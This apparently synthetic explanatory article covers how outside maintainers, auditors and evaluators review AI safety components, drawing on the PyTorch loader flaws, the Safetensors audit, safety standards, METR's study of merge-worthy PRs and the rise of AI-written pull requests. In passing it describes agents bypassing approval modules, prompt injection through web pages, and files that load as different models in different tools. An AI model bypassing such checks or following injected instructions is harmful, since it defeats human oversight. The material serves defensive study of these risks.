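# How outsiders review and accept safety-relevant AI components

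## What outside review and acceptance of an AI safety component involve

Outside review of AI safety components is the examination of parts of AI systems by people outside the organisation that built them. These parts may be code, trained models or add-on software. Outsiders also review the written arguments AI companies make for the safety of models they keep private. Some reviewers can reject a component, as maintainers of open-source software routinely do. Others, including the specialist organisations that test the largest AI companies' models, usually report their findings and leave the decision to the company.

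A component is a separable part of an AI system that someone can review on its own. It is safety-relevant if its failure could let the system cause harm or could conceal that harm. This includes software such as the code that logs what an AI agent did overnight. The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "safety component" more narrowly, as one that either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of people or property when it fails. A logging module that conceals an agent's misuse of a password is safety-relevant in the broader sense but might well fall outside the legal definition.

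The developer is the person or organisation that built the component. A maintainer has the authority to accept or refuse changes to a software project and is responsible for the project afterwards. An outside reviewer is anyone outside the developer's organisation who examines a component. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models or assesses a developer's safety practices.

Review means gathering or checking evidence about a component and reaching a judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes two activities within review. Evaluation measures a system's properties, and verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Acceptance is a decision to let the component into a project, adopt it, deploy it or rely on it, made by someone entitled to refuse.

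Acceptance does not require much examination. In Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, a contributor gains a junior role through a proposed change to the project's files. Under the project's governance rules, the change is accepted if no code owner objects within 72 hours.

### Four kinds of reviewable object

Code is the easiest kind of component to review. For example, a reviewer can read every line of a model-file loader, a function that reads a saved AI model from disk into memory, then run it and test it with hostile files.

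A guard model screens the inputs or outputs of another system for harmful content. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. The reviewer therefore mostly tests the model's behaviour, by running harmful and harmless text through it and counting what it misses and what it blocks by mistake. These counts hold for the kinds of text the reviewer thought to try.

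Reviewers can read the code of a module added to an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line), such as one that decides which files and passwords the agent may use. The developers of the SafeAI SDK, a small open-source project, require two maintainers to approve any change to boundary enforcement or credential handling, and one of the two must be responsible for security or compliance. Reading the module is not enough, because the agent may have another way to reach the same files. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a part in isolation and treat the result as a judgement of the whole system.

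The last object of review is a written safety claim about a model that stays private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, gives the example of a claim that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". A reviewer traces the reasoning from test results to conclusion. The Forum lists faults to look for, including circular arguments, contrary findings that the developer dismissed, and a lack of evidence of danger treated as evidence of safety. The reviewer works from a written account of the system, whereas someone reviewing a loader can examine the loader itself. The Forum acknowledges that the documents represent the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation.

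### One component, from submission to upkeep

PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, and its loader, `torch.load`, has a long enough history to show each stage. The loader originally relied on pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that can import and run arbitrary functions, so anyone who opened a stranger's model file gave that stranger a chance to run code on their machine.

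The repair began as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer submits for a maintainer to review. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* proposes a new option, with a short explanation of the security problem and a link to an earlier report. With the option on, the loader rebuilds only a short list of harmless types, such as numbers, text, lists and tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights). The record lists one approver, ezyang. Under PyTorch's governance rules, one maintainer's approval is enough for an uncontroversial change to go in, although the core maintainers can veto it and a relevant expert whom nobody consulted may later reverse it.

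PyTorch's developers accepted a safer loader but left it off by default, so users who had never heard of the option kept using the unsafe one.

Turning the safe mode on for everybody was a harder decision because it would break working programs, and PyTorch's rules call for open discussion of backwards-incompatible changes. The project began warning users in version 2.4. In November 2024, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the safe mode would become the default in version 2.6. Files of plain tensors would load as before. Files that stored whole model objects would fail unless the user turned the safe mode off, and some other files would load only if the user approved extra types one by one. As new evidence, the developer cited a case at ByteDance, where an intern had attacked large training runs by planting exploits in model files. The developer said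 only that the change would "incrementally improve" safety.

Later flaws justified that caution. A critical flaw reported in 2025, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, let a malicious file run code even with the safe mode on. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework* advised users to update or find another way of loading models. Another flaw followed in January 2026, rated 8.8 in the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). The loader failed to check that certain instructions meant for dictionaries were acting on dictionaries, or that the declared size of the data matched its real size. A crafted file could therefore corrupt memory and potentially run code without including a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 fixed this flaw.

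People who had no part in the original change also have to maintain it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, contained one call to `torch.load` without the safe option, although every other call in the same file had it. Hugging Face's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* corrected that call in January 2026 for users on PyTorch 2.2 to 2.5. The fix was partial because those versions predate the release in which PyTorch fixed the 2025 flaw in the safe mode itself.

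Users of still older versions get little help. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not upgrade described copying ten later changes into the old version and getting a series of errors. The reply was that such a port made little sense for software that old, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they should not do anyway. This is reasonable advice for one user but weaker as a general answer, because strangers now routinely share models.

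Hugging Face changed the file format instead. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a Safetensors file as a header of at most 100 megabytes followed by raw numbers, with no place for executable instructions. A loader for this format still needs review, but it doesn't have to restrict which instructions a file can run.

### Who can refuse what

A maintainer can keep a component out of a project by refusing it. In Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI workloads over many machines, a committer must approve a pull request before anyone can merge it into the project. Open-source licences generally still let the developer publish the rejected change in a separate copy. A company choosing parts for its own product has a similar but narrower power. It can decline a component, but its competitors can still use it.

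Regulators' power to block a model varies by jurisdiction, and the US rules were still in dispute in late 2026. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yet that same month the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models on national security grounds, though the Commerce Department later lifted the order. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports both that episode and Anthropic's proposal, in a letter of October 15, that officials should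 be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. A House bill of November 10 would go further by generally requiring developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

An evaluator usually has none of these powers, whether it tests remotely or is embedded in the developer's offices. It can turn down the work or decline to reach a favourable conclusion, but the developer can still release the model unless a contract or an audit law gives the evaluator's findings force. Brundage and colleagues add that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

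| Who | What they can refuse | Where the power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | A change to the project | The developer can publish the change elsewhere |
| Adopting company | Use of the component in its own systems | Other companies can still adopt it |
| Regulator | In some jurisdictions, a model's release or continued sale | At the limits of the law that grants the power |
| Evaluator | The assignment, or a favourable conclusion | The developer can usually release the model anyway |

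An evaluator's report therefore has practical effect mostly through the other people listed in the table, who need to see it first. After reading it, a customer may decline to buy, or a regulator may open a case.

### Red teaming, certification, peer review and endorsement

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to try to make it misbehave. It can supply some of the best evidence in a review. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts it with work that checks that safety measures are present, since red teamers look for ways to break them. But a list of successful attacks doesn't show how likely they are in practice or whether the component is good enough for its purpose, so someone still has to judge that.

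Certification is a formal statement that a thing meets a named standard, so unlike review, it can't be done without one. This is an obstacle because, as the Forum acknowledges, there is a lack of technical standards for testing the most capable models. The Forum says this also makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. For example, a certificate issued in 2024 for the safe mode of `torch.load` would have been wrong by the following year.

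In academic peer review, referees advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a manuscript, and they may never run the software. A published paper about a guard model has passed a review of its methods and argument, but the model's users still have to find out whether it works on their own traffic.

Endorsement is public support, and people often infer it just from a name on a document. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than forty authors from universities, evaluators and companies, and its first page has a note that, apart from the corresponding author, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim or the backing of anyone's employer. Similarly, when a developer mentions that an outside organisation tested its model, this does not imply endorsement, because the organisation may have found the model alarming.

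### Three awkward cases

Suppose thousands of companies use a package that nobody outside its author's team has ever examined. The companies that chose it have accepted it without reviewing it. Many others haven't even accepted it, because it arrived as a hidden requirement of another package and no one there decided to use it. Download counts therefore measure acceptance at most, and not review. A package can also stay popular despite a known fault. Pickle-based formats dominated model sharing even though, by Hugging Face's account, they carried a very real risk of running malicious code.

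If an evaluator reports a serious fault and the developer releases the model without fixing it, the model has been reviewed, and the review may have been excellent, but only the developer has accepted the model, by deciding to deploy it. The Frontier Model Forum would regard it as proper for the developer to make that decision, since it holds that outside assessment complements a company's internal governance and does not replace it. The objection is that the people who bear the risk had no part in the decision, and if the report stays confidential, they cannot even use it to decide against using the product.

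The last case is a merge by a maintainer who works for the developer. This is acceptance, because the maintainer could have refused. It is also outside review only if the change came from someone outside the maintainer's organization, so a Hugging Face maintainer of Safetensors provides outside review when examining a volunteer's code but not a Hugging Face colleague's.

Moving a project to a neutral owner does not guarantee outside review. The Linux Foundation has held the Safetensors name, repository and governance since April 2026, but two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. PyTorch grants membership to individuals and reserves no seats for companies, but according to an earlier version of its rules, only Facebook employees could complete a commit, because the process ran through Facebook's infrastructure. Checking whether a merge involved an outsider requires looking up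 the employers of both its author and its approver. The record of the `weights_only` change identifies its approver by a user name.

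## How maintainers review safety-relevant code and software modules

A maintainer who merges a change becomes responsible for it, so they have to consider more than whether the code works. Suppose a volunteer submits an approval module to an open-source agent framework. The module stops the agent and asks a person before the agent deletes files or spends money. Even though the code runs and passes its tests, the maintainer still has to decide whether the project needs the module and whether the design is sound, and find out where the code came from and who will maintain it.

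### The merge decision

The easiest thing for maintainers to judge is usually whether a contribution is needed. The framework may already have a permission system that does most of the same things, or its maintainers may have decided to leave approvals to the products that people build on top. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite earlier work on refused contributions in which common reasons included duplication and a mismatch with the project's direction, neither of which is a fault in the code.

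The maintainer then considers the design. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) reviews older research in which maintainers judged a change's quality, its fit with the project's style and architecture, and its test coverage. For the approval module, architecture matters most, because the agent may be able to bypass it. The maintainer also has to ask what happens if the module crashes or the person never answers. If the agent goes ahead anyway, the module is useless when someone most needs it, but if the agent waits forever, some users will switch the module off.

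Most projects run automated tests on every proposed change, which is called continuous integration. These tests mainly check that the change hasn't broken what already worked. The contributor's own tests tend to check that the module does what the contributor had in mind. If the module requires a person to approve commands, a careful maintainer would also want to test what happens when the approval never arrives and when the command changes after approval.

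Security reviewers assume that someone will attack the module. For example, the agent may have read a web page containing instructions meant to mislead it. The contributor may also be the attacker. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists suspected malicious code among the reasons maintainers refused changes they dismissed as low-quality AI output. Other reasons were failed builds, wrong fixes, too little verification and broken contribution rules.

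Provenance and licence are partly legal questions. The contributor needs the right to give the code away, and code copied from a project with an incompatible licence may have to be removed later. Many projects therefore ask contributors to sign a short statement about the origin of their work. This statement is harder to make about AI-written code, and some projects now have rules for such code. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required a human to be involved.

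Finally, maintainers consider who will fix the module when the framework around it changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about AI-written changes and found that few treated AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, validation beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answers questions and someone who will take responsibility for the code after the merge. The researchers distinguish reviewability from correctness because a correct change can still be hard to review if nobody explains it or takes responsibility for it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also surveyed 239 practitioners, possibly the same people, found that they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes. Both papers rely on self-reports,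 and reviewers may be less thorough in practice when they are busy.

Actual decisions are often much quicker. In the study of changes dismissed as AI slop, maintainers closed the majority without comment or review. Developers can also accept changes quickly. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers 387 AI-written changes to build files, which control how source code becomes a working program. Developers merged 61.4% of them, in most cases immediately after the automated checks passed and without further edits. Relying on those checks may be sensible for routine changes, but it would be a poor way to accept the approval module, whose most important failures are the ones its author didn't think to test.

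### Commit rights, second reviews, foundations and audits

Commit rights let someone change a project's main copy. Projects usually grant them to people with a record of good contributions, and trust in those people then replaces some later checking.

Requiring a second review protects a project against a stolen account or a careless reviewer. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, consider a project's process healthy if each change has approval from two maintainers who wrote none of its code. They also want maintainers to merge exactly the version they reviewed, because a contributor could otherwise alter it after approval. A project with only one active maintainer can't follow the two-approval rule.

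Neutral foundations deal with a different problem, a single company's control over a project its competitors depend on. A foundation takes over ownership and governance, but it doesn't normally read the code.

Outsiders usually read code closely only when someone commissions a security audit, in which specialists examine a specific version of the code for a set period. The auditors report what they find and often return to check the repairs, but they don't decide whether anyone should adopt the component.

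### Safetensors

Safetensors, Hugging Face's replacement for pickle files, which could run hidden code, went through nearly all of this. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that security specialists knew about the problem but much of the machine-learning community did not. Anyone could upload a model to the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models, and for existing PyTorch files, Hugging Face could only flag suspicious ones. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an uploaded model, since deleted, that tried to open a connection giving a remote machine control of the user's computer. Security researchers may have uploaded it.

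Safetensors is a file format whose main selling point is safety, so it needs evidence from someone other than its developer. Hugging Face, the AI research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI arranged for the security firm Trail of Bits to review the library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants worked from March 20 to 24, 2023, for a total of two person-weeks. They had the source code and documentation for one version. They ran automated analysis tools, read the core library and the Python code that connects to it, and examined the existing tests. They also wrote new tests that generated random data, saved it and checked that the loader returned the same data.

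The auditors recorded ten findings, none of them rated high severity. Three were medium, three low and three informational, and they couldn't determine the severity of the last. The most interesting finding was that the loader checked for gaps between tensors but not for extra data after the last one. An attacker could therefore append a second model in another format, and two programs could load different models from the same file. A reviewer might test the harmless model while users ran the other one. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors published their report as a PDF that was also a valid ZIP archive, containing four model files that could each be read in two formats.

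The auditors also found that the format's specification was too loose. The header uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, and programs that read JSON handle repeated names differently. Hugging Face's loader rejected files with repeated names, while an independent loader accepted them. The existing tests ran more than 87% of the lines in the core library, which Dahlgren and colleagues considered sufficient. But very few tests tried malformed or hostile input, which is the most important kind to test in a loader that opens strangers' files.

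On April 26 the auditors checked the repairs and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The loader now refused files with extra data at the end. The remaining finding concerned tensors of size zero. Hugging Face had banned them, but removed the ban after finding that PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors, so that those files would keep working.

A finding could be marked "resolved" without Hugging Face changing how the software behaved. The package included a tool for converting old PyTorch files to the new format, and the tool opened the old files in the unsafe way, so an attacker could use a malicious file to target whoever converted it. The auditors suggested adding a warning in the short term and, in the long term, using PyTorch's restricted loading mode or removing the tool. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message, which were weak protection against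 the risk the auditors had correctly identified. HiddenLayer, a security company, later demonstrated an attack on Hugging Face's conversion service that began with a malicious PyTorch model.

The sponsors and the auditors described the results differently. EleutherAI stressed that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution and called the library safe to use, though it conceded that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The auditors wrote of "significant flaws" and cautioned that their time-limited work had not produced a complete list. I think each description is defensible for the version it covers, since the auditors' summary covers the code before the repairs. "Safe" here means only that loading the file doesn't run code. The weights inside may still produce harmful behaviour, which a file-format audit can't detect.

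Hugging Face then adopted the format in stages. Transformers already loaded Safetensors files by default for users who had installed the package. After the audit, Hugging Face planned to install the package for everyone, then wait a few months before making Safetensors the default for saving models, so that users had time to update and could open the new files. By 2026 the format was the default for distributing models on the Hub, and by Hugging Face's count tens of thousands of models used it.

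The project's move to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 left the format and its programming interface unchanged. The project now has a published process for anyone to become a maintainer, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch might save models in the format. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, two Hugging Face employees predict that the move will strengthen the library's security guarantees. More contributors could have that effect. The auditors had also advised replacing JSON in the long term, but Hugging Face's 2026 description of the format still includes a JSON header. An incompatible change would now be far more disruptive than in 2023 because so many people depend on the format.

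### Why passing tests is not acceptance

AI companies often measure coding models by whether their changes pass automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, contains 500 issues from real open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked how many of the passing changes a maintainer would accept.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes to address 95 issues. For each change, the maintainers either said they would accept it or requested revisions and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

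METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which is a reason not to treat any single review as the truth. On average, they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the objections probably concerned final details.

METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by the 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than scores from the maintainers, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's error margins leave out the considerable uncertainty in the 68% figure. It is based on 47 changes, and a standard calculation puts the true acceptance rate between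 about 55% and 81%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Maintainers refused some changes over style or project standards. They refused others for the more serious reason that the change broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though it had passed the tests. This distinction matters more than the overall rate for a safety-relevant component, because an approval module that passes its tests but lets the wrong command through is dangerous, whereas a clumsy one is only a nuisance.

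The set-up favoured the models in some ways and hurt them in others. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and suggests that better prompting could remove many of the faults.

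*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online reply, concludes from METR's results that models had stopped improving at programming for over a year, but the data can't support that. METR estimated that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference.

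The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and I know of no equally careful study of later ones. Some commercial benchmarks set stricter standards than passing tests. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes one from the AI company Cognition, for which open-source maintainers wrote the merge criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, met those criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks in June 2026. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 34.7% on another benchmark's measure of "tasteful" solutions. These tasks differ from METR's, so the figures don't show a trend, but they suggest that in mid-2026, code that passed tests still often fell short of what a maintainer would accept.

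Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different solution that is just as good may fail. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it checked, though it hadn't picked them at random.

Tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to specify, and they can't show whether a project wants a feature or who will maintain it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 fixes from five coding agents, links failed merges to incomplete fixes and failing tests, but also to workflow and timing.

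### Accepting parts that someone else built

Carmakers and medical-device manufacturers have long had to accept software whose development they did not observe. Their safety standards offer two models for accepting it, which differ mainly in how much the supplier has promised.

The first comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A "safety element out of context" is a part that a supplier develops for safety-related use without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, describes the process. The supplier makes assumptions about the part's safety requirements and operating environment. It builds and tests the part to a stated level of rigour and provides the evidence. It then lists its assumptions in a safety manual, including the "assumptions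 of use", which are the conditions the adopter has to meet.

The adopter can rely on the supplier's evidence only if those assumptions hold. It must check that the supplier's assumed requirements match the real ones, confirm that it meets every assumption of use, and follow the manual or justify any departure. If something doesn't match, the adopter has to add protection or choose another part. Renesas, a chip manufacturer, describes using an impact analysis to work out what the mismatch affects. The adopter must also deal with functions it doesn't need, for example by making sure nothing can call them.

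The second model is for parts that come with no such promises. IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for third-party software whose development history or safety record the manufacturer doesn't know. The manufacturer may use such software but takes on the work of managing its risks, and the amount of work depends on the possible harm. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains that software falls into classes A to C, and that a failure in class C could cause death or serious injury.

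Most open-source AI components are closer to the second model. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* concludes that many open-source language models would count as software of unknown provenance in a medical device, and that the manufacturer would need better documentation from the models' developers to test them and estimate the risks.

The approval module from the start of this section could move towards the first model if its developer wrote down what it depends on. The list might look like this:

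| The developer assumes that | The adopter therefore has to |
|---|---|
| Every deletion and payment passes through the module | Remove or block any other route the agent could take |
| The agent can't change the module's settings | Run the agent without permission to edit them |
| The approver sees the full command and understands it | Choose and train approvers, and limit how many requests each one gets |
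| The framework is a version the developer has tested | Repeat the checks before updating it |

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database. If the adopter had given it a second command line that bypassed the module, the adopter broke the first assumption and the fault lies there. If every assumption held and the module still let the command through without asking, the developer built a defective module. Without a written list, each side can plausibly blame the other. (This is a division of engineering work. Legal liability is another matter, and open-source licences usually disclaim it.)

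A developer can abuse the method by assuming the hardest problem won't arise instead of solving it. The warning on the Safetensors conversion tool amounts to an assumption that users will convert only files they trust. But people want the tool largely because they have old files from strangers. An assumption that typical users can't satisfy shifts the blame to them without reducing the danger.

Neither standard fits learned components well. ZVEI's method does not assign software a failure probability, because a given fault either breaks a safety requirement or doesn't. This works for the approval module if it follows fixed rules. If a guard model decides which commands are risky, it will miss some of them, and the miss rate will vary with the kinds of commands the agent issues. The developer would then have to state an error rate and the data used to measure it, and the adopter would have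 to check that its own agent's commands resemble that data.

This gap has been known since at least 2017, when *An Analysis of ISO 26262* pointed out that the standard did not address the special features of machine learning. The paper recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because most safety techniques stop working if one learned model runs the whole system. A draft second edition of IEC 62304, published for comment by the British standards body BSI, acknowledges that training data has its own life cycle but leaves the validation of AI behaviour out of scope. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that existing rules on re-testing after updates will need to cover changes to models too. An adopter that accepts a guard model and then lets it update automatically is relying on a version that nobody has checked against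 its assumptions.

### Is open code reviewed code?

Open-source advocates have often argued that public code is safer because many people can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The argument depends on people actually inspecting the code, and there is direct evidence on how many do so for AI software.

In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski examined 25 popular open-source AI projects, including Transformers, LangChain, Ollama and Safetensors. None consistently met the auditors' standard of two independent approvals, and in many cases projects merged changes without any review. Nineteen ran no automated security analysis of their source code. Sixteen had no published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The auditors found no case in which a project verified a signature, checksum or provenance record for data it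 fetched from elsewhere.

Korczynski and Korczynski spent only four hours reading each project's code, and still found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI. They also set up fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, for one project that had never had it. This turned up nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. Finding this many problems with so little effort suggests that few people had looked before. Twelve of the projects had no publicly recorded vulnerabilities from the previous two years, but that may just be because nobody checked, since the researchers found no sign of security work on them. The figures are well over a year old, and some of these projects may have improved.

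Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers catch bad changes by sending deliberately flawed patches to developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without telling them about the experiment. The researchers said they had taken care to keep the flawed patches out of the kernel, and presented the results as evidence that such changes could get past review. Kernel developers later reported that reviewers had caught or ignored the invalid patches. The experiment involved only a handful of patches and the two accounts conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often review fails. In 2021 a senior maintainer barred contributions from the university, and volunteers put a great deal of time into rechecking hundreds of its earlier patches, most of which were fine.

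The xz case of 2024 was far more serious, because the attacker had become a maintainer. xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, depended largely on one volunteer. The attacker, using a pseudonym, contributed useful work for about two years, gained the volunteer's trust and got permission to publish releases, then hid a backdoor in two of them. A Microsoft engineer found it before the affected versions had reached most users, after noticing that logins on a test system were slightly slow.

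Public source code contributed to the discovery by helping him trace the cause. But ordinary review had not caught the backdoor, and the project had too few maintainers to require two approvals. The xz case also showed a weakness of commit rights, since the attacker's years of good work led people to stop checking so closely.

Both cases led to reforms. After the Minnesota experiment, the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and the conference that had accepted it introduced closer ethics checks. Kernel developers wrote guidelines that require researchers to get developers' agreement before experimenting on them. The guidelines protect volunteers from academics, but attackers will ignore them.

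After the xz attack, two open-source foundations warned maintainers to be suspicious of strangers who press for control of a project, and reported similar attempts at other projects. The attack also strengthened the case for reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the public source code and confirm that the result matches the released program. Korczynski and Korczynski recommend enforced review rules, automated security tools and clear channels for reporting flaws, and argue that projects can adopt all of these without slowing development much. The tools take little effort to add, but enforced review takes more of the maintainers' time, and xz's maintainers had hardly any available.

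## When maintainers receive more than they can review

Writing a plausible pull request used to take a contributor hours, which kept the number of submissions down. With AI coding tools it can take minutes, but a maintainer still has to read the change, work out what it affects and decide whether the project wants it.

Suppose a project has five reviewers who can each spare four hours a week. Together they can spend an hour on each of 20 submissions. If 30 arrive in a week, either each gets 40 minutes or ten go unread. If the project also requires two independent approvals, the 30 submissions need 60 reviews, and each review gets 20 minutes.

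Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. That total includes teams merging their own work, so it is a poor measure of what volunteers receive. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 294 widely used projects with more than two million pull requests and issues. In 2025, the number of pull requests rose and maintainers merged a smaller share of them. For people who contributed to a project only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the level the researchers' model predicted without the 2025 change. Other changes that year could also have contributed to the gap.

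In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of practitioners said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Each review may also take longer, because respondents wanted more explanation before accepting AI-written code. For a refactor (a change that reorganises code and is supposed to leave its behaviour alone) that had passed automated checks, 52.3% would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, compared with 19.7% if an AI had. The researchers treat the difference as an upper limit on the effect of AI authorship, partly because the question about AI always came second.

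### Apache DataFusion in 2026

Apache DataFusion is an open-source engine for running queries on large data sets. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

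The maintainers responded with several changes:

- They limited each contributor without commit rights to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, so that contributors had to choose which ones mattered most.
- They told AI agents to submit work only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing unsupervised submissions sooner.
- They used a script to find accounts that submitted unusually often, and closed those accounts' pull requests when the author ignored comments or pasted in unedited replies from an agent.
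- They moved automated tests onto the contributors' own GitHub allowances. The shared machines had become so busy that on some days tests took more than seven hours to start, and the wait fell to minutes.

Lamb also noticed that maintainers were increasingly approving changes apparently because a coding agent had approved them. He now tries to review approved changes before anyone merges them, and he asks for revisions much more often. One submission shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before the project merged it. In another part of the code, different contributors sent a series of small fixes that each caused new bugs and wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting such fixes and began a redesign.

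The number of open pull requests was still rising when Lamb wrote on December 1, although it might have risen faster without the limit.

### 1,786 flagged pull requests

DataFusion is a single busy project. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, by three researchers at the University of Namur, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop in a title or label. After removing 173 false matches from the 1,959 results, the researchers had 1,786 pull requests, dated from July 2024 to July 2026.

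Maintainers flagged at most a handful of pull requests a month until the middle of 2025. The monthly count then rose to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed near that level in June and July. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests. Two projects accounted for about 42% of the total: Transformers, with 454, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, with 291. Half of the 76 had fewer than five.

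Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests. Half of those they closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours. Most were small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files. That is close to the typical size in a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, when projects merged about 85%, so a size limit would catch few of them. About two-thirds linked to a reported issue, so requiring a link wouldn't catch most of them either.

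In their table, the researchers list only 439 of these decisions as unexplained, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most came without a reason. Just 100 of the 439 came from outside Transformers and Click. The stated reasons included 141 breaches of a project's AI policy and 122 changes that made no sense to the maintainer. In 117 cases, the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated.

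These figures are a lower bound on how often maintainers get such work, because many projects close unwanted changes without using the word "slop". The growth may also partly reflect wider use of the word. The low merge rate doesn't show that AI-written contributions are usually bad, since maintainers tend to apply the label to work they have already decided to refuse. The researchers also didn't check whether an AI had written each change, so some flagged contributors may simply have been inexperienced.

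### How projects have responded

The Linux kernel project permits AI assistance but requires contributors to declare it with an "Assisted-by" tag, and a person must sign off on the work and take legal responsibility for it. Reviewers can use the tag to identify AI-assisted work, but it doesn't reduce the number of submissions and it depends on contributors being honest. In the Namur study, authors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of the pull requests, though not all of the projects required disclosure.

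Godot, an open-source game engine, has stricter rules. Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* reports that the project bans autonomous agents, substantial AI-written code and AI-written text in conversations between people. A human must also review and approve every change. A ban lets maintainers refuse a submission without analysing it, which saves a lot of time when the AI use is obvious. When it isn't obvious, they have to guess. The ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their AI use.

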